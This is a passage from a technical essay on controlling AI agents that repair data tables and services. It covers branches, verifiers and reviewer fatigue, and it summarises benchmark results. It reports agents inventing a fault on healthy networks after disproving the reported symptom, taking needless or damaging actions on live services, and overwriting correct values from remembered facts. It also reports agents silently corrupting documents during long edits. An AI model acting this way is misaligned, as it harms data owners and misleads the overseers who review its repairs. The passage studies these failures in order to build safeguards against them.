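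| How long the copy lasts | Loss if healthy | Odds of a fault needed to prefer overwriting to quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| One week | $40 | 2 to 1 |
| 48 hours | about $1,030 | 64 to 1 |
| No copy | $5,000 | 312 to 1 |

Keeping a copy for a week lowers the required odds by a factor of about 156. For a shift of one standard deviation, the agent then needs about ten fewer hourly readings. A 48-hour copy helps much less in this example because one mistake in five is found only after the copy is gone. How long to keep the copy depends on how long it takes to find mistakes, which may be several weeks for a table that people read only at the end of the month.

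The agent can also write to a copy of the table that no other program reads. Nobody acts on wrong values while someone checks the repair, so the middle term becomes zero.

### Repairing a branch

A lakehouse stores a company's tables as files in the cloud and lets programs in several languages work on them. Staff at Bauplan, which makes one, have written several papers with outside colleagues about agents that repair data pipelines, the chains of programs that compute one table from another. Their method borrows from Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. A commit records which version of every table was current at a given moment. A branch is a separate line of commits, and a merge brings its changes into another branch, such as the production branch.

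Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, describe a repair that goes as follows:

1. A pipeline run fails. An engineer asks the agent for a fix and writes a verifier, a program that takes a branch and returns true or false.
2. The platform opens a branch from production. This copies no data, because the new branch points to the existing files.
3. The agent reads the data, changes the code and reruns the pipeline. All of its writes go to the branch.
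4. The platform runs the verifier on the branch.
5. If the verifier returns true, the engineer reviews the result and decides whether to merge it.
6. The merge switches all the changed tables to their new versions at once.

If a run fails partway through, production stays unchanged and the branch remains open for inspection. Without this protection, a half-finished repair could leave the retailer with corrected orders but a revenue table still computed from the incorrect ones.

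The verifier adapts proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which the user of an untrusted program sets safety conditions and the supplier provides evidence that the program meets them. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, tried it on one simulated fault, a clash between two Python libraries that made a pipeline crash. They report that success rates varied greatly between models but don't give the figures. When a model failed, as GPT-5-mini did, production was unaffected.

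Tagliabue and Greco present the prototype as a demonstration that the method is feasible, and the demonstration is convincing. It provides no evidence about false alarms, because the prototype repairs pipelines that have crashed and are therefore clearly broken. An agent that acts on a statistical alarm may be changing healthy data, and a branch protects production from that change only until someone approves the merge.

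Bauplan's system also runs at scale. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, 95% of them in about 80 milliseconds or less. Only about ten merge attempts in 100,000 conflict with another change. This conflict rate doesn't show how many of the merged changes were correct.

Sheng and colleagues used Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for states that break its rules, to find a case where agents can damage production data. Tagliabue and Greco had earlier said that agents could not do this. Suppose a run updates the first of three tables and fails, leaving its branch open. Another agent starts a new branch from that point and later merges it. Production now has a new version of the first table and old versions of the other two. Banning new branches from unfinished ones would prevent this, but such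 branches let an agent resume a failed run without recomputing everything, so Sheng and colleagues don't settle whether to ban them. In the meantime, an operator could have the verifier check that all the tables come from the same completed run.

### What a passing check can't show

A passing check is strong evidence for a repair only if right repairs pass much more often than wrong ones. Suppose the retailer's verifier checks that a column has no gaps, all prices are positive and the row count is close to yesterday's. If 99% of right repairs and 60% of wrong ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a repair is right by only 1.65. The comparison with payment records in the previous section multiplied the odds of a fault by 180.

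*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes more thorough checks. The system tests new code on 10 rows, then 100, then 1,000, before running it on the whole dataset. It also applies fixed rules to detect silent damage, such as a filter that drops 95% of the rows without an error message. These checks find crashes and gross errors with little computation, but small samples often miss rare errors. An error that affects one row in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in the first sample, 10% in the second and 63% in the third. Khurana does not guarantee that the results are correct in meaning when the true answers are unknown.

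Repeated attempts weaken a check further. Sheng and colleagues see an advantage in letting agents try several strategies on lightweight branches and having a verifier compare them. But if each wrong repair has a 5% chance of passing and the agent tries 20 independent ones, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The operator can limit the number of attempts, or hold back some records for a final check that the agent can take only once.

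The verifier may return true for both the repaired and the unrepaired data, in which case its result is no reason to prefer the repair. The platform should therefore run the verifier on the production data first and refuse the merge unless that data fails. False alarms are still possible, because data from an unusual but healthy hour can also fail a check.

### ClueBot NG

ClueBot NG is a program that scores Wikipedia edits with a neural network and reverts those that look like vandalism, without anyone approving each revert. Its operators choose a false positive rate, which determines how much vandalism it catches. In November 2010, a user called Crispy1989 wrote in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) that the rate was 0.25% and that people generally considered this acceptable in exchange for eliminating over half of all vandalism.

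A false positive rate usually means the share of good edits that the program wrongly reverts. Suppose 7% of 10,000 edits are vandalism, and the bot catches half of it with a false positive rate of 0.25%. It reverts 350 bad edits and about 23 good ones, so about 6% of its reverts are wrong. Another participant in the discussion took the 0.25% to be the share of caught edits that were good, which would mean about one wrong revert instead of 23. An operator who sets a limit for a data agent should make sure everyone involved means the same rate.

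The same participant asked for a limit on how often the bot could revert one editor. ClueBot NG now reverts the same user on the same page at most once a day, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement a limit and configuration for same-user-same-page reverts in Automoderator* (2024). Automoderator, a newer tool from the organisation that runs Wikipedia, originally had no such limit. It left alone an edit that directly undid one of its own reverts, but it would keep reverting a contributor indefinitely if they changed the text slightly each time. Its developers added a setting that lets administrators cap the number of reverts per user and page in 24 hours.

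A cap on repeat reverts makes sense because the second revert rests on almost no new evidence. If the classifier misjudged an edit once, it will probably misjudge a slightly different version too. The contributor's decision to restore the text is only weak evidence that the edit was good, since vandals also restore their edits. The equivalent rule for the retailer is that if an employee restores a value the agent overwrote, the agent should leave it alone and ask.

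### Automatic indexing in Azure SQL

An index is a lookup structure that helps a database find rows quickly, but it takes up space and slows updates. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues) describes a service that creates indexes automatically. Creating an index is a write action because it changes the system that handles the data, but it leaves the rows alone, so a mistake slows the database and is easy to reverse.

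The database predicts how much work each query would take with the new index. Roughly 20–30% of the improvements it predicts turn out to increase the query's work instead, so the service measures the effect of each change after making it. Microsoft says this validation takes 30 minutes to 72 hours, with the longest times for queries that run rarely. The service removes the index immediately if performance gets worse at any point, and also removes it if it brings no significant improvement. It has reverted around 11% of the indexes it created because they slowed queries down.

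Even with this protection, Azure SQL Database leaves automatic index creation and removal off by default. If a user applies a recommendation through a database command instead of letting the service do it, nothing validates or reverses the change. Railway's API had a similar gap at the time of the PocketOS incident.

A related feature, on by default, corrects query plans, the steps a database follows to answer queries. If a new plan is slower than the last good one, the database goes back to the old plan. *Query plan regressions got you down?* (theSQLSith, 2026), a post on Microsoft's SQL Server blog, describes two versions of the test for a slower plan. The original needed at least 15 runs of each plan and acted if the average processor time had risen by more than three standard deviations. When run times varied widely, a plan could take twice as long on average and still go undetected.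 The newer test, Welch's t-test, allows for unequal variation and can begin after three runs of the new plan. If the result is uncertain, the database waits for more runs and tests again.

According to theSQLSith, these repeated tests reduce both false positives and false negatives. They should catch more slow plans. But checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly requires a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, and theSQLSith mentions no such adjustment in the post and gives no false alarm rate.

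Early checks are also biased toward fast runs because those finish first, as theSQLSith acknowledges. A new plan might complete 15 runs in milliseconds while others are stuck for minutes, and the database would evaluate the plan on the fast ones alone. An optional setting adds another check five minutes after the plan changes. A data agent can make the same mistake if it evaluates a repair on the first files to arrive, since the files with problems may well arrive late.

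### Canary tests at Netflix

Netflix runs canary tests, in which a small random group of users gets a new version of its software while a control group keeps the old one. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) found that developers kept rerunning tests designed for a single use, hoping to spot problems early. To measure how often this caused false alarms, they ran 100 simulations in which both groups had the same distribution, testing after every new pair of observations until each group had 5,000. At a nominal 5% level, two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the simulations, while the paper's sequential test raised none.

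The sequential test draws a band around each group's observed distribution. The bands are wide enough to contain the true distributions throughout the test with high probability. If the bands separate at any point, the groups differ. The test can detect a problem that leaves the average unchanged, such as a few users waiting far longer for a film to start.

Continuous checking makes the bands wider. With 10,000 observations per group and a 1% limit on false alarms, each band extends about 3.0 percentage points above and below the observed distribution, compared with 1.7 if the data are checked only once. Continuous checking needs about three times as many observations to match the precision of a single check.

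Netflix has plenty of observations. In one test on real users, the new version made films start later, which the test detected after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. The previous method would have needed 30 minutes or more. The system alerted developers, who could fix the release before it reached everyone.

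A test that stops only when it finds a problem could run forever on a good release. Lindon and colleagues therefore also stop the test when the bands show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance chosen by the developer. With a tolerance of five percentage points and the same 1% limit, the retailer's test could need about 58,000 rows per group. If the table receives 100 rows an hour, split between two groups, that would take about seven weeks.

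If the agent changes an import job, it can keep a random control group by sending a random half of the new files through the new version and the rest through the old one. A sale or a holiday then affects both halves, so a lasting difference between them must come from the change. None of the retailer's other monitors have this advantage. The method works only for data that are still arriving, so the agent can't use it to decide whether to rewrite last month's orders.

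### How a write changes later evidence

A before-and-after comparison doesn't show what would have happened without the repair. Suppose the agent repairs a table whenever at least five of the hour's 100 rows have missing values. After a false alarm, the next hour has fewer than five such rows about 95% of the time, whatever the agent did, so a useless repair will nearly always appear to have worked. An agent that learns from these apparent successes will become more confident in its false alarms.

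Corrected values also narrow the baseline, as deleting the highest prices did in the first example, and the effect can build up. Suppose the agent replaces every reading more than two standard deviations from the average with the average itself, and recomputes the baseline from the corrected data each week. On healthy, normally distributed data, it replaces about 5% of readings in the first week, 9% in the second, 15% in the fourth and 31% in the eighth. With a limit of three standard deviations, the share replaced settles almost at once at slightly over 0.3%. Computing the baseline from the original readings avoids the problem at either limit, but the agent must keep those readings and exclude from the baseline any that someone has confirmed as faulty.

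A repair can also hide the fault that made it necessary. If a supplier sends prices in cents and the agent divides them by 100 every night, the table looks correct and nobody asks the supplier to fix the file. If the supplier later fixes it anyway, the agent will divide correct prices by 100. To prevent this, the operator can monitor the incoming files as well as the finished table. The operator can also monitor the number of repairs per day, since a steady run of identical repairs is a reason to fix the source.

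The detector also has to restart after each alarm. When the retailer's CUSUM raises an alarm, its score is at least 7.36, and each healthy reading lowers it by only about half a point. If the agent repairs the table but doesn't reset the score, one high reading can trigger a second write based on evidence from before the first.

The time from a restart to the next alarm helps show whether the repair worked. At an ARL of 10,000, a healthy table has about a 0.3% chance of a false alarm within 30 checks. If the repair failed and the average is still off by one standard deviation, the next alarm typically comes after about 15 checks. A second alarm that soon is strong evidence that the first repair didn't work, and repeating it is unlikely to help. The agent should stop and call someone, much as ClueBot NG leaves a page to human editors after one revert.

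### Many small approvals

Data or models can deteriorate over a year even if every change passes its test. Medical researchers call this bio-creep. They may approve a new treatment because it isn't much worse than the current one, then compare the next treatment with the new one, and so on until the approved treatment is far worse than the original.

Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the same risk in medical software whose manufacturer keeps updating its machine learning model. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), they simulated rules for approving such updates automatically. Bio-creep occurred regularly under rules that offered no guarantee on the error rate. Two rules with such a guarantee controlled it and had little effect on the approval of useful updates.

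Suppose the agent proposes an update to the retailer's model of tomorrow's demand every week, and the operator accepts any update that loses at most half a percentage point of accuracy compared with the current version. After a year, accuracy could be 26 points lower even though every update passed. The tolerance in Netflix's tests carries the same risk if developers compare each release only with the one before. Lindon and colleagues mention a strong concern that small regressions accumulate.

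A rule that allows no loss doesn't prevent a decline, because tests sometimes pass harmful updates. If the agent proposes 100 harmful updates in a year and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass.

An error budget sets one limit for the whole series of tests. The operator could divide a 5% chance of ever approving a harmful update among all the tests, but the later tests then become very strict, as they do for an endless series of supplier files. A 5% limit on the false discovery rate is less strict but suits this problem poorly, because it would allow about five harmful updates for every hundred useful ones, and a single harmful update might do more damage than many small improvements repair.

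A budget also depends on stable conditions. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up paper, points out that these procedures control the error rate only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution throughout. A retailer's customers change too much for its data to meet the second condition.

A simpler protection is to keep the original model and use the newest data to compare every update with both the original and the current version. If the total loss since the start must not exceed two points, a series of half-point losses cannot go unnoticed for long. For corrected tables, the retailer could do the same by checking a random sample of rows against payment records every month, including rows the agent corrected long ago.

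### Human approval

In the last step of Bauplan's procedure, an engineer approves the merge, so how well this step protects the data depends on how carefully the engineer checks. At an ARL of 10,000, about two thirds of the retailer's alarms are false, or about 440 needless proposals a year. A reviewer who catches 90% of them lets 44 through, while one who has grown tired of the alarms and catches only 20% lets 352 through.

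Lindon and colleagues write that false positives can erode developers' trust in canary tests and slow releases while developers search for problems that don't exist. They base this on experience at Netflix and did not measure how much less attention developers paid. It still suggests that human approval can't make up for a carelessly chosen threshold, because the false alarms that reviewers are meant to catch also make their approval less reliable.

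The number of proposals is another problem. Sheng and colleagues expect verification to become the bottleneck soon, because agents can explore data faster than people can review the results. If agents created 200,000 branches a week and only 1% led to a change that needed a five-minute review, reviewing them would take four people working full-time. Reviewers could finish much faster by approving every change without reading it, and nothing in the system would show that they had done so.

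On Wikipedia, bots act first and people correct them afterwards. Each language edition decides whether to use Automoderator, and its administrators can switch the tool off and follow its estimated false positive rate on a dashboard. Acting first works because every revert is easy to undo and the editor whose text disappeared usually notices. But when an agent overwrites a row in a stock table, the change may go unnoticed, so the operator has to name someone who will receive a list of the changes and has a reason to check it.

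The retailer could combine the two arrangements. The agent would make reversible writes by itself and send a daily sample of them to the people who use each table, while permanent deletions would wait for approval. Since deletions should be rare, the reviewer would have time to look at the original records and the evidence from outside the stream. But a reviewer who almost never sees a bad proposal may stop checking. The operator can test for this by occasionally submitting repairs known to be wrong, on a branch that can't be merged, and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

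## How often language-model agents raise false alarms and make wrong repairs

The number of bad repairs that reach a reviewer depends on how often the agent reports a fault in healthy data and how often it repairs a real fault wrongly. A false-alarm limit covers only the first error, so an operator needs a separate rate for each.

Almost nobody has measured how often language-model agents raise false alarms or make wrong repairs in production. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advise a person, and six investigate without changing anything. The other two can change a live system, but neither has been evaluated in a controlled production test. The available evidence therefore comes from benchmarks, and most of those cover networks or online services rather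 than data tables.

### False reports about healthy networks

Many benchmarks can't measure false alarms because every test contains a fault. An agent that blamed something every time, without looking, would never be wrong about whether a fault exists, and an agent that believed every report would look as good as one that checked.

*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 test cases on eight emulated computer networks, which run real networking software without the physical equipment. In 72 cases the network was healthy, but a helpdesk ticket reported a fault, such as a gateway that kept dropping out. Three agents each investigated every case three times, with the same 22 diagnostic tools and a limit of 20 turns. Claude Code and SADE both used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and SADE also had written procedures for diagnosing common faults. The third agent, ReAct,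 is a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, and ran on GPT-5.

The agents diagnosed real faults well, with an average score of 0.93 out of 1 when the ticket was accurate and 0.96 when it named the wrong device as the cause. On healthy networks, Claude Code reported a fault in 11% of the runs it finished, ReAct in 16% and SADE in 24%.

In the logs, the agents usually disproved the reported symptom, then kept probing until they found a harmless feature of the network to present as the cause. This is much the same mistake as looking through slices of healthy sales data until one seems low. A simple protection for the retailer is to let the agent act only on the stream that raised the alarm. Anything else it notices would need its own test on fresh data.

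SADE raised the most false alarms of the three, even though its reasoning on healthy networks was rated the best supported. Tseng and colleagues suggest that its extra procedures gave it more things to blame. A reviewer who judges proposed repairs by how well the agent argues for them could easily approve repairs based on these false alarms.

The wording of the ticket also affected how often agents reported a fault. The researchers rewrote each false ticket in several styles while leaving the network unchanged. Of the runs in which each agent gave an answer, the table shows the share in which it reported a fault.

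| Ticket | Claude Code | ReAct | SADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 11% | 16% | 24% |
| Non-technical, certain of the cause | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 51% | 32% | 28% |
| Unsure, with no device names or addresses | 74% | 45% | 34% |

With the vaguest tickets, Claude Code also ran out of turns in 49% of runs, so it correctly declared the network healthy in only about 13% of runs. A monitor's alarm should therefore make a specific claim that the agent can test and reject, such as "More than 4% of prices have been missing since 3 a.m." An alarm like "the orders table looks unusual" gives the agent no definite claim to reject and encourages it to keep looking for a fault.

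These rates apply to agents checking a fault that someone has already reported, much as an agent does when it investigates a monitor's alarm. The retailer's 500 monitors, each with an ARL of 10,000 hourly checks, produce about 440 false alarms a year. If an agent confirmed 11% of them, it would make about 48 needless repairs, close to the 44 that get past a human reviewer who catches 90% of false alarms. If it confirmed 24%, it would make about 106.

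If the agent also confirms 95% of real faults, its confirmation multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.95/0.11, or about 8.6. Odds of 1 to 2 at the alarm then rise to about 4 to 1, which is high enough for the reversible overwrite in the earlier example but far too low for a deletion. With a false-alarm rate of 24%, the odds rise only to about 2 to 1. With a rate of 47%, the average of the three agents on the vaguest tickets, they are about even.

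Rates on real tickets could be better or worse, because the researchers wrote the tickets themselves, as real ones are hard to obtain. The technical ticket they print as an example ends by asking the agent to confirm the fault, so some of the errors may come from agents following that instruction.

### Reading raw measurements

A language model can also do the monitoring itself by reading the measurements and deciding whether something is wrong. *TelecomTS* (Feng, Varvarigos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data from a laboratory 5G mobile network. Each sample covers 18 measurements over about 13 seconds, and 80% of the test samples were normal. The anomalies included radio jamming and simulated faults.

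The paper reports what share of the anomalies each model found (recall) and what share of its alarms were true (precision). Since there were four normal samples for every anomalous one, the share of normal samples that a model flagged is

recall × (1 − precision) / (4 × precision).

| Model | Anomalies found | Alarms that were true | Normal samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% | 100% |
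| GPT-4.1, with a warning | 61% | 17% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a warning | 86% | 19% | 89% |
| o4-mini, with a warning | 58% | 25% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a warning | 47% | 24% | 36% |
| Mantis | 80% | 80% | 5% |

GPT-4.1 flagged every sample when it wasn't warned that such data naturally fluctuate. With the warning, it flagged normal samples at a higher rate than anomalous ones, so an alarm slightly lowered the odds of an anomaly. An alarm from o4-mini or DeepSeek-R1 multiplied those odds by only about 1.3. A burst of traffic, such as a phone produces when it streams video, was enough to cause a false alarm.

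Mantis is a smaller model designed for time series, not a language model, and the researchers trained it on labelled samples from the same network, an advantage the language models didn't have. All four language models date from early 2025, so newer ones may well do better. But even Mantis's 5% would be far too high for the retailer. If 5% of healthy checks raised an alarm, 500 tables would produce 25 false alarms an hour, 500 times as many as monitors with an ARL of 10,000. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but make Mantis miss more anomalies.

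Language models did far better on more regular data. In *Structured Frequency-Domain Evidence for LLM-Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Seo, Son and colleagues (2026) gave models series of 1,000 readings, along with a plot, and asked them to mark any anomalous stretches. They then added a summary of the cycles in each series, overall and within short windows, because language models are poor at working these out from a list of numbers. The summary raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's main accuracy score from 67 to 74 out of 100.

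On series with no anomalies, the summary raised the false-alarm rate from 0.20 to 2.17. The paper doesn't give a unit, but these are almost certainly percentages, because about 508 of the 1,600 test series were normal, and 1 and 11 false alarms among 508 series give exactly these figures. The counts are small, but such an uneven split is unlikely to be chance.

An operator who looked only at the accuracy score would have adopted the summary without noticing that false alarms on healthy data had risen elevenfold. In series whose anomalies had little to do with cycles, however, the share with a wrongly marked stretch fell from 7.3% to 5.9%, so the extra evidence didn't make the model flag more in every kind of series. Seo and colleagues repeated the accuracy test on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, but don't report false-alarm rates for them.

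A rate of 0.2% is impressive compared with the results from the 5G network. The type of data probably explains much of the difference, since regular series contain fewer harmless jumps that a model could misread. The rate also applies to a single check of a finished series. If the retailer's agent checked the latest 1,000 readings every hour and the checks were independent, a rate of 0.2% would give an ARL of only about 500 checks, and 2.17% would give about 46. Successive checks share most of their readings, so the real ARL would probably be longer, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

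### Repairing one incident at a time

Agents in *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) could carry out repairs, while those in *FaulT-Bench* only proposed them. *SREGym* has 90 problems, each set in a live online service running on a test cluster. Most involve a single fault, such as a wrong network port, but some combine several. The researchers tested three agents, Claude Code, Codex and Stratus, with models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5.

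The agents correctly diagnosed 38% to 73% of the problems and repaired 40% to 79%, depending on the agent, the model and whether there were distractions. Claude Code did best overall, correctly diagnosing the problem and repairing it in 61% of runs without distractions.

The distractions were small, temporary disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashed and restarted by itself. They lowered every agent's diagnosis rate, by about ten percentage points for Claude Code. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the problem. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it didn't fit the disturbance the agent was already investigating. A data agent faces the same risk when a sale and a broken import job fall on the same day.

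The agents also repaired 22% to 62% of the problems they had diagnosed wrongly. Sometimes a standard remedy for the symptom happened to work. In other runs the agent noticed that the service was still failing and tried something else. Stratus, which can undo a failed attempt and try again, had the highest repair rate.

This kind of luck is much less likely with data. An agent can tell whether it has repaired a service by checking whether the service answers requests again, but a table with its gaps filled looks complete whether the new values are right or wrong. The success rate for data repairs is therefore probably closer to the rate of correct diagnosis, unless the agent can compare its result with an independent source such as payment records.

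### Repairing many faults at once

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under much heavier pressure. Each run introduced about 60 faults into a live service over an hour, with around six active at any time. Every two minutes the agent received the full history of alerts and had just under two minutes to work. The benchmark removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and only repairs made before then counted.

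For each fault, an agent earned a third of a point for correctly grouping the fault's alerts, another third for also identifying the cause, and the last third for also repairing the fault. The tests covered nine agents, each with the models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and a fixed set of rules that used no language model.

The best score, 41.3 out of 100, went to an agent that left most of the grouping to a rule engine and used Kimi K2.5 for the diagnosis and repair plan. This agent identified the cause of 49% of the faults but repaired only 1.7%. The fixed rules came second, with 33.5, and had the highest repair rate, at 2.4%. No agent with a language model repaired more than 2.3%.

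Most agents that acted usually chose the right service but applied the wrong remedy. With Kimi K2.5, the simple ReAct agent took 46 actions, 44 of them aimed at faults it never repaired. In another run, Claude Code correctly identified a faulty service that only needed its previous version restored, but it first tried two settings changes and a patch. When it restored the old version, the fault had only two minutes left to run. Tian and colleagues describe this as a central reason for failure.

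Two of the agents took 46% and 47% of their actions on services with no active fault of their own. This is the benchmark's closest measure of needless writes, but a rough one, because a service can misbehave when the fault is in another service it depends on.

The researchers compared the number of failed or slow requests in each run with the number in a run where nobody intervened. With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine agents increased that number, by between 3% and 51%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, by less than 1%. The fixed rules increased it by 11%.

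These comparisons are less reliable than they look. One agent never took any action, yet its runs had 7% and 1% fewer bad requests than the run without an agent, so differences of a few per cent mean little. Another agent took only five actions in three runs with Kimi K2.5 and ended up 24% worse. Either those five actions were very damaging, or results vary widely between runs. Still, the comparisons show that an operator can't assume an agent's actions are better than doing nothing.

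The pressure explains much of the low repair rates. When a run had five faults, all of which stayed until the end, ReAct with Kimi K2.5 repaired half of them. With ten faults it repaired 18%, and in the full test it repaired 0.6%. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not account for the whole decline. Tian and colleagues also chose inexpensive models and note that neither was the most capable available.

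The time limit matters less for data, because a broken table usually stays broken until someone repairs it, and a quarantine can give the agent more time. The failure to find the right remedy is more worrying for an agent that repairs tables.

### Repairing tables

The best evidence about data comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, which appeared online in November 2026. They asked whether language models repair a table from the evidence in it or from remembered facts about the world. One of their tables lists American hospitals, with errors in which an "x" replaces a letter or digit. A model that knows the hospital can restore its name from memory.

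The researchers therefore made copies of the table with fictitious hospitals. One copy used names built from English words and another used meaningless syllables, but the errors stayed in the same cells. They measured repairs with the F1 score, which is

2 × correct repairs / (cells changed + errors in the table).

For the columns with names, addresses and other identifying details, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 0.88 with real hospitals to 0.50 with word names and 0.16 with syllables. GPT-6.1-Sol's fell from 0.94 to 0.71 and 0.62. The models seem to have relied on general knowledge about the hospitals. They didn't appear to have memorised the benchmark itself, since a separate test found no sign that they could recite its rows.

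A low score can mean that a model left errors alone or that it replaced them with new ones. The paper reports the number of correct repairs as well as the score, so the two cases can be told apart. The table below shows how many cells each model changed, as estimated with the formula. There were 219 errors to repair.

| Model | Word names: changed | Correct | Syllable names: changed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
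| GPT-6.1-Sol | about 120 | 120 | about 105 | 100 |
| GLM-5.3 | about 205 | 117 | about 120 | 32 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | about 205 | 116 | about 135 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 195 | 104 | about 130 | 28 |

Judging by the separate scores for finding errors, at least nine in ten of the changed cells were damaged. False alarms were rare here, partly because a stray "x" is easy to spot. But with syllable names, DeepSeek-V4-Pro put a wrong value into about 100 damaged cells. That is worse than leaving the "x" in place, because a wrong but plausible name no longer looks like an error.

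GPT-6.1-Sol came much closer to what an operator would want. It left about half of the errors uncorrected, but nearly every change it made was correct. Some of its success with syllable names came from regularities in how the researchers built them, but it was just as accurate with word names. The comparison isn't quite even, since GPT-6.1-Sol and GLM-5.3 used a little extended reasoning and the other two models used none.

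A model's training data is unlikely to contain much about the retailer's product codes and supplier names, so they are more like the fictitious hospitals than the real ones. A good score on a public benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent will perform on a company's own data.

In this test the models received only 20 rows at a time, each about a different hospital. The full table lists the same hospitals many times, so a damaged name often appears intact in another row. Baran, an older repair program that uses no language model, scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on both real and fictitious names when it was given the whole table and the locations of the wrong cells. An agent that can look up other records of the same product needs to guess much less.

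Models don't always use the evidence available to them. In a table of films, some years appeared as a range such as "2014 2015 2016", and the middle year was correct in 88% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct year for 91% of these rows when the films were real. When the films had word names instead, it was correct for only 18%, because it mostly chose the first year, even though the ranges were the same. The prompt didn't specify which year to pick.

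Repairs that only involve formatting went better. In a table of beers, some cells ran a city and its state together, and the models had to separate them. GPT-6.1-Sol repaired all 127 cells, whether the table used real names or either kind of fictitious name. GLM-5.3 repaired between 116 and 120. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired at most 22, so an operator still has to test the particular model.

### Overwriting correct values

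A model's knowledge of the world can also lead it to damage correct data. Yang and colleagues gave well-known films a different director and treated that name as the correct value for the table. With the standard prompt, the commercial models changed 68% to 100% of these names to the real director. When explicitly instructed to rely on the evidence in the table, they changed 0% to 40%, depending on the model.

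Something similar could happen if the retailer sells a well-known phone below the list price. The agent may "correct" the price to the one it remembers. The instruction helped a lot, but some models still had an error rate that no operator would accept for overwriting data. A safer rule would be to reject any new value that the agent can't trace to a specific record.

A benchmark can also count a wrong repair as correct. In one table of medical articles, the "correct" version contains dates that a spreadsheet had converted into another form. Of the 461 repairs in this table credited to a cleaning program that uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 434 reproduced the spreadsheet's conversion. Operators who test an agent on their company's own data should first check a sample of the "correct" answers by hand.

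### Damage during long editing jobs

An agent can also accidentally damage correct data while making another change. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in April with 19 models and documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and computer code.

The researchers used pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model splits a ledger into separate files by expense type, then merges them back into one ledger in date order in a new session. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. They ran ten such pairs in a row and compared the final version with the original, using a program written for each type of document.

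| Model | Intact after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 79% | 72% |
| Average loss of the three | 5% | 18% | 25% |

The 19 models lost an average of about 50% of the document after 20 edits. The best model lost roughly 1% per edit, which a reviewer could easily miss. Results after two edits also did not reliably predict results after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both kept about 91% after two edits, but after 20 GPT-5 had kept 48% and Kimi K2.5 64%.

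Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping at least 98% of it intact. Models also did relatively well with database files. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in 11 of the 52 fields. These models were among the strongest at the time, but OpenAI has since released newer ones, including GPT-6.1-Sol, which did very well with the hospital table, so the losses may now be smaller.

In the main test, the models had to write out the whole document again after every edit, which gave them many chances to alter something by mistake. Laban and colleagues thought tools might help, so they let four of the models read and write files and run code. Scores fell by another six percentage points on average, and by about three points for GPT-5.4. The models still relied more on rewriting files than on running code, and the tools gave them much more text to keep track of.

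The benchmark deliberately leaves out jobs that a short program could do alone, and many data repairs are jobs of that kind. For example, the retailer's agent can convert a supplier's prices from cents to dollars with one database command that changes one column in that supplier's rows, without retyping anything. To keep other changes out of production, the operator can require the agent to declare in advance which cells it will change. Before any merge, a separate program compares the repaired branch with production and refuses the merge if any undeclared cell differs.

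## Can a language model's score be held to a false-alarm limit?

Benchmarks measure the false-alarm rates of particular agents on particular tests, but an operator would rather choose the rate in advance and make the agent keep to it. One approach is to have the model report how sure it is that a table is faulty and let it act only above some score, such as 90%. Even if the model's percentages are accurate, they don't limit false alarms.

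### Calibrated scores and false-alarm rates

A score is calibrated if it matches how often tables are faulty, so that nine in ten tables scored 90% are faulty. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy tables the agent flags. Suppose a calibrated model checks 1,000 tables at each of two companies, scores every table either 90% or 0%, and flags those at 90%.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
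| Tables scored 90% | 100 | 900 |
| Healthy tables among them | 10 | 90 |
| Tables scored 0%, all healthy | 900 | 100 |
| Share of healthy tables flagged | 10 of 910 (1.1%) | 90 of 190 (47%) |

The model is equally well calibrated at both companies, but the false-alarm rate is about 40 times as high at company B, where faults are common.

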